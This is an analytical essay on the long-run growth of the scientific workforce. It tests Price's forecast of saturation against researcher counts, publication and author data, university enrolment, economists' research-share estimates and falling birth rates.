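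The largest economies (the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the 27 present members of the European Union) together had 4.5 million researchers in 2009 and 7.2 million in 2021. China changed its definition of a researcher in 2009, but none of these economies made a similar change between then and 2021.

| | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2007–2013 | 3.2% | 22 years |
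| World | 2014–2018 | 3.3% | 22 years |
| Five large economies | 2009–2018 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Five large economies | 2018–2021 | 5.4% | 13 years |

Price expected newer countries to keep the world total doubling every ten to fifteen years, as it had before. The total has grown more slowly for most of the period on record. If it had doubled every fifteen years, the 6.4 million researchers of 2007 would have become nearly 11 million by 2018. Growth did reach the old rate after 2018, but only for three years in these figures. It depended on China, where the number of researchers rose by nearly 9 per cent a year, and on the uncertain jump in the American count.

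The growth rate for 2007 to 2013 is the least certain. If UNESCO's total for 2007 counts China's researchers by the country's old definition, it is about half a million too high to compare fairly with the 2013 total, and the doubling time for the world's researchers in that period was about 15 years instead of 22. The figure for 2014 to 2018 is not affected.

Ayan and colleagues object that the count of 7.8 million researchers is based on employers' reports from the G20 countries, although universities in more than 160 countries award doctorates. Their own data set covers 105 countries but has no data on Saudi Arabia, Kenya or Nigeria. These gaps affect the growth rate less than they affect the total. If uncounted countries employed a tenth of all researchers, and the number of researchers there grew by 8 per cent a year, the worldwide growth rate would rise from 3.2 to 3.7 per cent.

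### Work outside the definition

The total number of researchers is much less certain than its growth. The official American figure for research personnel, which includes technicians and support staff, was 2.2 million full-time equivalents. Ayan and colleagues compared it with a census survey of college graduates, in which 3.4 million people named research and development as their main work activity, 6.1 million named it as their second, and another 11.3 million spent at least a tenth of their time on it.

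To convert the headcount to full-time equivalents, they gave a full-time worker a weight of 1 if research was the main activity, 0.25 if it was the second and 0.1 if it was a smaller part of the job. The result was 5.7 million, 2.6 times the official figure. The lower weights are guesses, but people who named research as their main activity alone account for 3.2 million full-time equivalents, almost 50% more than the official count.

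Extending the survey's results to other countries gave 23 million full-time equivalent researchers worldwide, compared with 14 million in UNESCO's figures. A headcount of everyone whose main or second activity is research came to 97 million. This extrapolation assumes that graduates elsewhere do research about as often as American graduates do, which is doubtful for countries with few research jobs. The totals also use a much broader definition of "scientist" than Price had in mind.

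The official counts understate the growth of the workforce if informal research has grown faster than formal research, and overstate it if firms have relabelled existing engineers as researchers, perhaps to classify more of their spending as research. One year of survey data is not enough to determine which has happened.

The counts also don't measure quality. They include a Nobel laureate and an engineer who adjusts a washing machine's software on equal terms, so they provide no evidence for or against Price's claim that the number of good scientists increases only as the square root of the total.

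### People or money

A country can run short of research money without running short of researchers, and counts of researchers are a poor way to tell which shortage it has. In Britain, research spending fell from 2.24 per cent of gross domestic product in 1981 to 1.87 per cent in 1991, and the number of researchers stayed level, which fits a shortage of money. But over the next ten years the share fell further, to 1.60 per cent, while the number of researchers rose by 42 per cent.

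The counts allow a direct test of Price's rule that doubling the number of scientists doubles the cost of each one. According to MEXT's figures, American research spending was about $137,000 per researcher in 1981, or 9.8 times the gross domestic product per inhabitant. In 2020 it was about $489,000, or 7.7 times. Spending per researcher fell relative to gross domestic product per inhabitant even though the number of researchers nearly tripled.

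Even so, total research spending has passed the level where Platt expected it to settle, a little over 3 per cent of national resources. *Discovery*, from the American government's science statistics agency (NCSES), puts 2024 research spending at 3.4 per cent of gross domestic product in the United States, 3.6 per cent in Japan and 5.1 per cent in South Korea.

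## Papers and the people who sign them

Official counts of researchers start in 1981, too late to show how growth changed in the 1960s and 1970s. Publication records go back to the seventeenth century, and the number of papers is still growing at about the rate Price thought normal. But papers are a poor guide to the number of scientists. Since 2000, the number of papers has grown about one and a half times as fast as the number of university researchers, and the number of people who sign papers appears to have grown faster than either.

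### Three centuries of papers

Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, counted the 38.5 million publications that Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, lists for 1980 to 2012. The number published each year grew by 2.96 per cent annually, doubling every 23.7 years. To cover earlier years, they sorted the 756 million references in these publications by the year of the work cited. They then fitted a segmented regression, which divides a time series into periods with different growth rates and estimates the rates and the years when they change.

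The number of cited works grew by 0.45 per cent a year from 1650 to about 1753, a doubling time of 156 years. It then grew by 2.35 per cent a year until 1926, doubling every 30 years, and by 8.13 per cent a year until about 2000, doubling every 8.9 years. The number falls steeply after that because few authors had yet had time to cite the newest work.

The last positive rate exaggerates the growth of science, because scientists lose interest in old papers. Suppose they become 5 per cent less likely to cite a paper with each year of its age. Even if the number of papers published each year never changed, each year's papers would then receive about 5 per cent more references than the previous year's. If the number of papers grew by 3 per cent a year, the increase in references would be about 8 per cent. Bornmann and Mutz mention this effect, along with gaps in the index's coverage. Tijssen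 and colleagues nevertheless cite Bornmann and Mutz's study as showing that research output has grown by 8 to 9 per cent a year since the 1980s, almost three times the study's rate for publications.

Six years later, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) published a new study with the same main title, *Growth rates of modern science*. They combined Web of Science with Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions. Dimensions goes back to 1665. They fitted one model to all four databases, let each have its own size and growth rate, and used statistical estimates for the early years that some databases lack. Publications grew by 4.10 per cent a year over the whole period, doubling every 17.3 years. A model that split the period into four stretches fitted much better.

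| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1809–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Only the second and fourth periods fall within Price's range of ten to fifteen years. Bornmann and colleagues link the changes of pace to industrialisation, economic depressions and the world wars, but did not test these explanations.

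They attribute the difference from the earlier study's 2.96 per cent to the longer period they covered. This cannot explain the rate of 5.08 per cent since 1952, because that period includes every year of the earlier study. The difference more likely arose because the later study used running totals and the earlier one used yearly numbers. If yearly output had grown by 5.08 per cent until 1980 and by 2.96 per cent afterwards, the running total would have grown by an average of 4.1 per cent a year between 1980 and 2012, which accounts for about half of the gap. The rest may come from the newer databases, which cover more of the literature.

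Bornmann and colleagues also tested Price's logistic curve. A single exponential fitted better for all publications and for the life sciences, while the logistic fitted slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. A model with several periods of exponential growth fitted better than both. These results are weak evidence against Price, because a running total that follows a logistic curve levels off only if publishing stops. If yearly output levelled off instead, the total would keep rising in a straight line, and the logistic curve would fit badly even though yearly output had stopped growing.

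Their running total for Britain grew by 8.65 per cent a year between 1959 and 1983 and by 6.42 per cent afterwards, although the number of British researchers hardly changed in the 1980s. Even if British scientists had published the same number of papers every year for a decade after 1983, the total would still have grown by about 6 per cent a year.

### Papers per university researcher

Tijssen and colleagues found that the yearly number of papers in Web of Science tripled from 2000 to 2021, growing by 5.5 per cent a year, while the number of full-time equivalent researchers at universities in 47 countries roughly doubled. Papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3, but the increase levelled off after 2015.

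They conclude that Price was wrong, since science is still expanding vigorously. But he expected world science to keep growing while the leading countries slowed, so a world total can't refute that part of his forecast. Their figures also show how misleading paper counts can be. A doubling in 21 years means growth of about 3.4 per cent a year, well below the range Price considered normal, while the number of papers grew at a rate well within that range over the same years.

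The rise in papers per researcher is probably smaller than it looks. The count of papers covers the whole world, including companies and hospitals, but the count of researchers covers only universities in the 47 countries. If other countries' share of the papers grew from 3 per cent to 10 per cent, which is about the highest it can be, papers per researcher within the 47 countries rose by 53 per cent instead of 65 per cent.

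Web of Science has also added journals that already existed. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study by Michels and Schmoch, who found that the number of articles in the index grew by 34 per cent between 2000 and 2008, but by only 17 per cent after they excluded the effect of wider coverage. Allowing for this as well would reduce the rise in papers per researcher to about a third.

China had a large influence on the ratio of papers to researchers. Its papers in the index grew by 15 per cent a year and its researchers by 6 per cent, so its own ratio rose more than fivefold. The rise was still more than threefold after allowing for the narrower definition of a researcher that China has used since 2009. Some Chinese scientists probably published just as much before, in journals that the index did not cover.

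The number of papers followed spending much more closely than it followed the number of researchers. University research spending also roughly tripled, so spending per researcher rose by about half. The number of papers per unit of spending has fluctuated around the same level since about 2003. Someone who estimated the number of researchers from the number of papers would therefore have mistaken much of the extra spending per researcher for extra researchers.

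### Counting astronomers

Knödlseder avoided this problem by counting the authors themselves. He took 716,990 refereed papers from 1800 to 2025 from the Astrophysics Data System, an index funded by NASA, and kept only papers that the index assigns to astronomy alone. These papers yielded 2.7 million author records, most of them duplicates, which he merged by comparing names, employers and years of activity. This left 297,972 people. As a check, he compared his estimates for four European institutes with staff numbers that include postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, and the two agreed to within about 20 per cent.

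The number of authors rose sixfold between 1950 and 1970, or 9.4 per cent a year. Growth slowed sharply between 1970 and 1975 and has averaged 4.3 per cent a year since then, a doubling time of 16 years. The rate has recently risen, from 4.0 per cent a year before 2000 to 4.7 per cent since, and 5.1 per cent over the last decade.

China and India account for much of the acceleration. Over the last decade the number of authors grew by 13 per cent a year in China and 10 per cent in India. The United States still had the most in 2025, with 13,865 of the 59,940 people who signed a paper, followed by China with 8,971. At the growth rates of the last five years, China would overtake the United States in 2029. The number of astronomers in China now doubles every five years, the rate Price estimated for Chinese science as a whole in 1961.

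In 1982 the astronomer Theodor Schmidt-Kaler explained the break of the early 1970s much as Price might have. According to Knödlseder, he attributed it to worldwide financial difficulties, the impossibility of sustaining growth in the number of scientists, and perhaps a limited supply of talented people. The number of authors has since grown about sixfold.

The logistic curve fails here by a wide margin. On that curve, a fall in growth from 9.4 to 4.3 per cent a year would mean that the workforce had reached 54 per cent of its ceiling and could not double again. It has grown eightfold since 1975. But Schmidt-Kaler was right that the earlier pace could not last. At 9.4 per cent a year, the number of astronomers would have grown nearly ninetyfold over the same fifty years.

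The timing of the slowdowns is also evidence against a shortage of talent. Growth slowed in physics around 1965 and in astronomy in 1970, just after the first Moon landing, while the earth sciences had no comparable break. A general shortage of able people should have affected all three at about the same time. Knödlseder attributes the boom and its end to the space race, which fits the timing in astronomy well.

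He thinks national ambitions in space are also driving the present growth in China and India. As evidence, he notes that the number of Chinese astronomers has risen in step with the country's rocket launches, at about 100 authors per launch since 2010. This evidence is rather weak, because almost everything connected with Chinese science and industry grew in those years.

The break is less pronounced in older counts, which used an index that also covered neighbouring fields and reports by amateurs. In that index, Davoust and Schmadel found 8,278 authors in 1969 and 19,208 in 1985, growth of 5.4 per cent a year. Jaschek, who added older sources, estimated a doubling time of about ten years for 1952 to 1980. This is close to the nine and a half years that Knödlseder's figures give for the same period, but both are averages across the break and so don't show it.

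Incomplete author lists could also distort the growth rate. The Astrophysics Data System cut lists off after the tenth name until about 1986 and at various lengths until 1994. Few papers had so many authors then, and someone left off one list would often appear on another. Even if the cutoffs hid a tenth of all authors in 1975, correcting for them would lower annual growth since then only from 4.3 to 4.1 per cent.

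### More authors for every researcher

The number of astronomy papers grew by only 2.0 per cent a year after 1975, less than half as fast as the number of authors. The ratio of papers to authors in a year fell from more than 2 in the nineteenth century to 0.3 in 2025. By contrast, the output of university researchers rose from 2.0 papers each to 3.3.

Much of this contradiction comes from the counts of papers, since the two counts of people grew at fairly similar rates. The number of publishing astronomers has grown by 4.7 per cent a year since 2000, and the number of university researchers grew by about 3.4 per cent a year up to 2021. The number of papers in Web of Science grew by 5.5 per cent a year, far faster than the number of papers in astronomy.

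Astronomers now work in much larger teams and write longer papers. Until about 1960, most papers in the field had one author, and the average is now about ten. The average length has grown to about 12 pages, so the number of pages published rose by 3.2 per cent a year. Knödlseder's selection may also contribute, because he left out papers indexed under both astronomy and another field. If such papers have become more common, the omission has reduced his count of papers more than his count of authors, since an author needs only one purely astronomical paper to be included.

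Large teams allow astronomers to publish less and still have longer publication lists. The average author signed 1.6 papers in 1965 and 3.4 in 2025. Dividing 3.4 by about ten authors per paper gives the 0.3 papers per author.

Other fields have changed in the same direction, usually more slowly. The Publication Plan's *New investigation reveals the number of authors named on research papers* (2016) reports The Economist's analysis of 34 million articles in Scopus. Between 1996 and 2015, the average number of authors on a paper rose from 3.2 to 4.4. The average author signed 2.3 papers a year, up from 2.1, but the number of papers divided by the number of authors fell from 0.64 to 0.51. One suggested reason was guest authorship, the practice of naming people who contributed little or nothing.

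Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019) found in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* that the number of authors in the field had grown faster than the number of papers, and that greater collaboration explained only part of the difference. Single-author papers fell from 34 per cent of the total in 1990 to 11 per cent in 2012. Li and colleagues compared 2010–2012 with 2023–2025 using preprints, which authors post online without waiting for a journal. The average author appeared on 53 per cent more papers, but teams grew by 80 per cent, so the total number of papers divided by the total number of authors fell by 15 per cent.

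*Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) covers a longer period, about a century. In its data, the number of authors doubled every 10.4 years, slightly faster than the number of papers, so output per author was roughly constant or slightly falling. Bornmann and colleagues also cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for coauthors, Fanelli and Larivière found that early-career scientists published no more than their predecessors had, and in most cases less.

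So papers per author have fallen while papers per university researcher have risen, which can happen if the number of authors has grown much faster than the number of researchers. The Scopus figures, combined with those of Tijssen and colleagues, suggest that for every ten full-time equivalent university researchers, there were about 20 papers and 33 authors in 2000, and about 33 papers and 65 authors in 2015. The levels are uncertain because they mix two databases, but the number of authors per researcher seems to have roughly doubled.

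Some of these authors are hospital doctors, company scientists, technicians or students without a salary, and university counts of researchers mostly leave them out. Others are lecturers who each count as only a fraction of a researcher.

Many others publish only briefly. Of the people who signed an astronomy paper in 2025, 24 per cent had never signed one before, and half had been publishing for seven years or less. Jaschek estimated that about half of all astronomers in the 1980s were occasional authors, and that the world had only about 9,000 permanent astronomers in 1985.

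In astronomy, a rise in short careers added only a little to the growth in the number of authors. Authors with careers of 11 to 45 years fell from about 55 per cent of the total in the nineteenth century to about 40 per cent in 1970. Spread over a century, that change would make the total number of authors grow about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the number with long careers.

Turnover has been much faster in computer science. Li and colleagues divided preprint authors into those who published in both 2021 and 2025 and those who published in only one of those years.

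| | Authors | Papers per author, 2021 | Papers per author, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Published in 2021 only | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |
| First appeared after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| Returned after missing 2021 | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |
| All authors in 2021 | 155,620 | 0.50 | – |
| All authors in 2025 | 308,583 | – | 0.49 |

Authors active in both years wrote 41 per cent more, but the average barely changed because so many newcomers wrote little. Part of the 41 per cent increase comes from people advancing in their careers. In astronomy, the average number of papers signed in a year rises from 1.3 for beginners to almost 8 after thirty years. The university figures may reflect a similar pattern. A count of paid researchers includes more established scientists than a count of authors does, so output per paid researcher can rise while the average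 for all authors stays flat or falls.

The number of authors doubled in those four years, but the number of computer scientists almost certainly did not. About three-quarters of the people who posted their first computer science preprint between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, either in computer science journals and conferences or in fields such as medicine and engineering. Many apparent newcomers had therefore changed where they published or what they worked on. If the same proportion holds for the 203,928 authors who appeared after 2021, only about 50,000 were new to publishing.

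### Estimating scientists from publications

The ratio of papers to people changes at very different rates, depending on who is in the count.

| People counted | Period | Change in papers per person, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in astronomy (Knödlseder) | 1975–2025 | −2.2% |
| Authors in computer science (Li and colleagues) | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | −1.2% |
| Authors in all fields (The Publication Plan) | 1996–2015 | −1.2% |
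| University researchers (Tijssen and colleagues) | 2000–2021 | +2.4% |

If we know only that a field's papers are increasing by 5 per cent a year, these ratios allow growth of anywhere from 2.5 per cent a year in researchers to 7.4 per cent in authors. The doubling time could be 28 years at the slower rate or less than ten at the faster. Price would have regarded the faster rate as normal and the slower one as a serious slowdown, so we cannot tell from a count of papers whether growth in the number of scientists has slowed.

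Yearly counts of authors are more useful, particularly for the decades before governments counted researchers. Knödlseder repeated his count for physics and the earth sciences, which gives growth rates for three fields over 175 years.

| Growth in authors per year | 1850–1900 | 1900–1950 | 1945–1975 | 1975–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 2.6% | 0.6% | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Earth sciences | 3.0% | 2.9% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
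| Physics | 1.6% | 6.1% | 11.3% | 4.0% |

Growth slowed in all three fields after 1975, as Price had expected for the leading countries, but it has continued for the fifty years since. In astronomy and the earth sciences, it has been faster over that period than in either of the two half-centuries before 1950. Growth in the three decades after the Second World War was unusually fast compared with the rest of the record.

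The early figures also cast doubt on Price's view that the number of scientists had doubled every ten to fifteen years for centuries. Between 1850 and 1900, the number of authors in these fields doubled only every 23 to 44 years. These rates are rough, because the numbers were small and the index may lack some older journals, and other fields may have grown faster. But if they are even approximately right, the rate Price considered normal was unusually fast for these sciences, and slower growth after 1975 is not in itself a sign that they were nearing a limit.

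## Why growth outlasted the forecast, and how long its sources can last

Half a century after Price's forecast, the number of researchers worldwide was still growing by more than 3 per cent a year. Sociologists have credited the spread of universities, and economists a rise in the share of workers who are researchers. Neither university enrolment nor the share of researchers can exceed 100 per cent, so both explanations imply that growth must eventually slow. But at recent rates, the world would need about another fifty years to reach the share that the average rich country already has.

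### How students pay for research

*Is More Science Really Less Science?* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth of science to an "education revolution". Countries began to send a large fraction of their young people to university, and universities gave their teachers time and laboratories for research. The arrangement began in nineteenth-century Germany, where universities in Berlin, Göttingen, Heidelberg and elsewhere combined limited teaching with research, set up laboratories and seminars in which students worked alongside professors, and began to judge professors by their publications.

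Baker and colleagues traced the spread of this model through 3.3 million papers from the first and fifth year of each decade between 1900 and 2020. The papers come from the science, technology and medical journals that receive about 95 per cent of all citations. The study includes every paper from 1970 onwards. It uses a weighted random sample for earlier years, because the index often lacked authors' addresses and the team had to look them up in old journals and staff lists.

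| | 1900 | 1950 | 1980 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people in higher education | 0.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% | 30% | 40% |
| Universities and colleges that published papers | 130 | 260 | 7,270 | 38,200 | about 41,000 |
| Countries that published papers | 26 | 36 | 162 | 206 | 220 |
| Papers with a university author | 30–50% | 55% | 66% | 85% | 90% |

The table may exaggerate the jump in institutions and countries between 1950 and 1980. A weighted sample can give a good estimate of the number of papers, but it misses any university whose papers all fall outside the sample. Also, many of the countries on the 1980 list were still colonies in 1950. Enrolment, which does not depend on the sample, also rose fastest in those three decades. Baker and colleagues write that enrolment rates doubled about every eight years in the first half of the century, but their figures give a doubling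 time of 18 years before 1950 and nine years between 1950 and 1980.

Students matter because the money for teaching them also pays for research posts. A university that needs someone to teach chemistry hires a chemist on a full salary and expects her to spend part of the week on research. Outside grants buy equipment and pay assistants, but Baker and colleagues argue that even generous grants do not cover the cost of permanent staff and buildings. They estimate that a large American research university may have 80 to 100 undergraduates for each of its core scientists, and that postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and technicians often outnumber these scientists two to one.

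At those ratios, a university with 20,000 students supports 200 to 250 core scientists and another 400 to 500 people who assist them. If 10,000 more students enrol, it hires at least 100 more scientists, even if no government has decided to expand science.

If this is how growth works, the number of university researchers should rise about as fast as the number of students. Worldwide enrolment rose from about 100 million in 2000 to 269 million in 2024, or 4.2 per cent a year, according to *Number of students in higher education more than doubled in 20 years*, a UNESCO announcement reprinted by Ethical Marketing News. The number of university researchers in the 47 countries that Tijssen and colleagues studied grew by about 3.4 per cent a year over nearly the same period. The two rates are fairly close, although they cover different sets of countries. Baker and colleagues cite studies of eight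 countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in which the teaching subsidy tracked the output of papers more closely than population or government science funding did.

This explanation fits people who write papers better than researchers in general. In Japan, companies employ three-quarters of all full-time equivalent researchers, and tuition fees don't pay their salaries. Universities trained these researchers, but companies had to want to hire them. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) puts more weight on demand, arguing that growth has continued because governments and industries still want more research and will pay for it. He adds that funding has grown more slowly than the number of scientists competing for it, so the success rate of grant applications is falling in most countries. This could be an early sign of a limit, but it could also mean that each scientist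 now applies more often.

Rising enrolment is a limited source of growth. The proportion of young people in higher education doubled more than seven times between 1900 and 2020, but from 40 per cent it can double only once more. Growth has already slowed, and since 1980 the proportion has taken 24 years to double. By 2024 it had reached 43 per cent worldwide and 80 per cent in Western Europe and North America. If every region reached 80 per cent, the world figure would not quite double.

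### Whether Price was wrong

Baker and colleagues call Price's prediction "strikingly false" because scientists now publish about 3.5 million papers a year in mainstream journals. Sobkowicz cites them when he writes that the saturation Price expected has "conspicuously failed to arrive".

Part of this criticism misreads Price. Baker and colleagues take the prediction from *Little Science, Big Science* and treat "scientific doomsday" as an event Price expected, with fewer discoveries and economic damage on the scale of the Great Depression. In the passage about people and dogs, Price presented doomsday as the absurd result of continued growth at the old rate, to argue that growth would have to slow first. He also placed it up to a century ahead, so even a literal prediction could not be shown to have failed before 2063.

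In 1965 Price forecast that growth would slow in the leading countries while developing countries kept world science growing. The growth in the world's output of papers fits his forecast, as does some of the evidence that Baker and colleagues present. They describe the "centre of gravity" of science, the average location of the world's papers with each country weighted by its output. It lay in the middle of the Atlantic in 1900 and had reached the coast of North America by 1940. It has since moved back east, as European universities recovered from the war and East Asian ones expanded.

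They also report that the workforce is growing more slowly. By the estimates they cite, the research workforce has tripled in richer countries and doubled in middle-income countries since 1980, which implies doubling times of roughly 25 and 40 years, far longer than Price's ten to fifteen. They say that the number of new university scientists has been growing more slowly than it did in the early twentieth century, and they credit collaboration with keeping the number of papers growing exponentially. They concede that Price was right to expect exponential growth to slow eventually to more moderate rates.

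A study of 89 million papers found that the number of scientists doubled every 11 years between 1900 and 2015. But the study counted authors, and the number of authors has grown faster than the number of paid researchers.

Part of the criticism holds. After 1995 the research workforces of the leading countries grew well beyond the curve that Price's dates imply, and the expansion of universities helps explain why. Price treated talent and money as close to their limits, but in 1950, around the time he began his counts, only about one young person in 77 worldwide went on to higher education. As higher education expanded, it trained many more people who could do research and created paid posts for some of them, so the ceiling rose as the workforce approached it. Price had allowed that a new growth curve might start when an old one reached its ceiling, but he did not foresee that mass higher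 education would start one.

His forecast was therefore too pessimistic about the rich countries but too optimistic about the world as a whole, where the number of researchers has mostly been doubling only about every twenty years.

### A larger share of a larger workforce

Economists explain the growth of research with an identity:

researchers = research share × workforce

As with papers and authors, the growth rate of the total is roughly the sum of the growth rates of the two factors.

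In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), the economist Charles Jones applied this to the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain. He chose these five because most of the world's research took place there and few other countries had figures from before the 1980s. Between 1950 and 1993, the number of researchers in the five countries grew by 4.8 per cent a year. The rising share of workers who did research contributed 3.6 percentage points of this, and growth in the workforce contributed the other 1.2.

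At that pace the number of researchers doubled every 14 years, which is within Price's normal range, and grew eightfold over the whole period. The rising share accounts for two and a quarter of those three doublings. If the share had stayed at its 1950 level, the number of researchers would have grown only 1.7-fold. Price's dates imply that over the same years the number would grow about sixfold in the United States and fourfold in Europe. The comparison is loose, because Jones estimated some of the early figures himself and his group includes Japan, which Price had not listed among the slowing countries.

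Some of the measured rise in the share may come from changes in record-keeping. Jones notes that research became more formal, so surveys may now include work they would once have missed. If the true share rose at only half the measured rate, the number of researchers grew by 3 per cent a year, and the rising share still accounted for 60 per cent of that growth.

Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, extended the calculation to 2007 and found that the number of researchers had grown by 4.2 per cent a year since 1950. Their results imply that about 3.1 percentage points came from the rising share of workers who did research and about 1.1 from growth in the workforce. If this study and the earlier one counted the same countries, growth in the number of researchers slowed to a little over 2 per cent a year after 1993.

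*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives a rough split for the United States alone, with 2 per cent a year from the rising share of workers who do research and 1 per cent from the growth of the workforce. This is much weaker evidence because Jones did not measure the share. He assumed how fast the workforce grew and how strongly research raises productivity, then calculated how fast the share must have risen to fit American economic growth.

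In all three calculations, most of the growth comes from the rising share. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent of the workforce, so it must eventually level off, and after that the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the workforce. This is a modern form of Price's saturation argument. It does not require a logistic curve, and it gives no date for the levelling off. Price expected trouble within decades, having started from a broader group that made up 2 per cent of the American labour force. Jones started from a share of less than 1 per cent and wrote in 2002 that the upper limit "does not seem likely to bind in the near future".

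The argument matters to economists because it bears on income growth. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so in Jones's theory income per person depends on the total number of ideas, and its long-run growth depends on growth in the number of researchers. He calculates that growth in American living standards would fall from 2 per cent a year to about 0.3 per cent once the research share and other temporary sources of growth, such as longer schooling, stopped rising. There is a separate dispute over whether more researchers bring proportionate progress. Jones cites Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that steady improvement in computer chips came to require 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s, while Baker and colleagues deny that science is in decline.

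Jones thinks the slowdown may already have begun. In the United States, growth in the number of researchers fell from 3.4 per cent a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1 per cent in 2003–2018, and in the OECD it fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent. With China and Russia included, growth barely slowed, from 3.2 per cent a year in 1991–2003 to 3.0 per cent afterwards. This pattern resembles Price's 1965 forecast, but at a lower rate of growth.

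The size of the American slowdown depends heavily on the year chosen to divide the series. The number of researchers grew by nearly 4 per cent a year between 1995 and 2003, then hardly at all until 2011. Dividing the series at 2003 separates the fast years from the slow ones, while dividing it at 1995 leaves almost no slowdown. Extending Jones's second period to 2021 makes little difference to his result, raising that period's growth rate only to about 2.3 per cent.

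### How much room is left

The world could keep adding researchers for a long time just by catching up with the countries that already have the most per worker. UNESCO's figures imply about 9 million full-time equivalent researchers in 2018. If the number has kept growing by 3.3 per cent a year, it is now about 11.7 million. The world has 8.3 billion people, and if four in ten of them work, that would be about 3.5 researchers for every 1,000 workers.

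The table compares this with three higher levels: the average for OECD countries in 2024, the target in the SDG Index, and South Korea's present level. The SDG Index is a yearly assessment of countries' progress towards the United Nations' development goals, and its target is the average of the best performers. The last two columns assume that the number of researchers keeps growing by 3.3 per cent a year.

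| Level | Researchers per 1,000 workers | Rise in the world's share | Doublings | Years if the workforce grows 1% a year | Years if the workforce stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 11 | 3.1-fold | 1.7 | 50 | 35 |
| SDG Index target | 15 | 4.3-fold | 2.1 | 64 | 45 |
| South Korea | 16.7 | 4.8-fold | 2.3 | 69 | 48 |

When the workforce is growing, researchers take longer to reach any given share of it, because part of the increase in their number only keeps pace with that growth. A larger workforce also has room for more researchers. After fifty years of growth in both, the world would have about five times as many researchers as now, rather than three times.

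How long growth can last depends more on its rate than on the level chosen as its limit. The number of researchers in the largest economies grew by 5.4 per cent a year between 2018 and 2021. At that rate, if the total workforce stayed constant, the world would reach the OECD's average share of researchers in 22 years and South Korea's in 30.

Jones estimated a similar amount of room for growth by a different method. He noted that the United States, Western Europe and Japan have about a seventh of the world's people, and suggested that the number of researchers could grow by a factor of three or even seven as other countries develop. A sevenfold rise would require either that the rest of the world had almost no researchers to begin with, or that the rich countries also increased the share of their people who do research. China already has more researchers than the United States, so a threefold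 rise is more realistic.

These levels are still rising. Between 2015 and 2024, the research share in the average OECD country grew by between 2.4 and 4.9 per cent a year. The world's share rises by about 2.3 per cent a year in the table's slower case, so rich countries may be moving ahead as fast as the rest of the world is catching up. According to the OECD, Austria, Belgium, Denmark and Finland, like South Korea, have more than 2 per cent of all workers in research and development jobs, including technicians and support staff. The OECD average is almost 1.6 per cent.

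Poorer countries would first have to train many more people. Science, engineering and computing professionals make up about 7 per cent of employment in the OECD, but less than 2 per cent in India, Indonesia, Argentina and Peru. To match the OECD's share of workers in research today, India would need more than half as many researchers as it has scientists, engineers and computing professionals, most of whom do work other than research.

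### Fewer births

The workforce is the only lasting source of growth in this account, and it is likely to shrink in many countries. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. Jones reports that in 2015–2020 the rate was 1.7 in high-income countries as a group and in China, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. It was 2.2 in India and 2.5 worldwide.

At 1.7 births per woman, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the one before. If generations are thirty years apart and nobody immigrates, the workforce eventually shrinks by 0.7 per cent a year. The share of workers who do research would then have to rise by 0.7 per cent a year to keep the number of researchers constant, so doubling the share once would offset a century of decline. For the number of researchers to keep growing by 3.3 per cent a year, the share would have to rise by 4 per cent a year, which would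 take the average OECD country past South Korea's present level in about eleven years.

Births today will have little effect on the number of scientists over the next two decades, because someone born in 2026 who finishes a doctorate at 27 will enter research in 2053. By the 2050s, the share of the world's workers who do research may be approaching the level rich countries have now. If that share then levelled off while the total workforce was shrinking, the number of scientists would peak and decline.

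Falling births can also reduce the demand for scientists, since universities with fewer students need fewer teachers. Baker and colleagues point to South Korea, which is merging and closing universities because it has too few young people. They still find its example somewhat encouraging, because it enrolled almost all of its young people in higher education, while about 60 per cent of the world's youth are not yet enrolled. The enrolment rate is only 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and 30 per cent in South and West Asia. Baker and colleagues are unsure how far many countries in Africa, South America and parts of Southeast Asia can expand higher education in the same way. They also warn that political attacks on universities, such as those in Hungary and the United States, could damage research.

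### Women, poorer countries and migration

Women held 31.1 per cent of the world's research jobs in 2022, up from 29.4 per cent in 2012, according to UNESCO figures in the Society of Women Engineers' *Global STEM Workplace*. If women did research at the same rate as men do now, the world would have 38 per cent more researchers, equal to about ten years of growth at the recent rate. But at the 2012–2022 pace, women would take another 110 years to make up half of all researchers.

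The PIE News reports that 114 women were in higher education worldwide for every 100 men in 2024, so a lack of women at university is no longer the main obstacle. Women remain under-represented among doctoral students, and the gap is wider among inventors. Jones cites a study of American patents in which women made up less than 3 per cent of inventors in 1976 and less than 12 per cent in 2016. He also cites evidence that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors, and that girls, children from poor neighbourhoods and children of some races have less of this contact, even when their mathematics scores are equally good.

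China and India are a larger potential source of researchers. Fernald and Jones noted in 2014 that the two countries had more than a third of the world's people, and expected them and other emerging economies to keep the number of researchers growing rapidly for at least several decades. They pointed out that China awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 was awarding 25 per cent more than the United States. If researchers made up as large a share of the population in China and India as in the United States, China would have nearly 5 million more researchers than now and India nearly 6 million more, which would almost double the world total.

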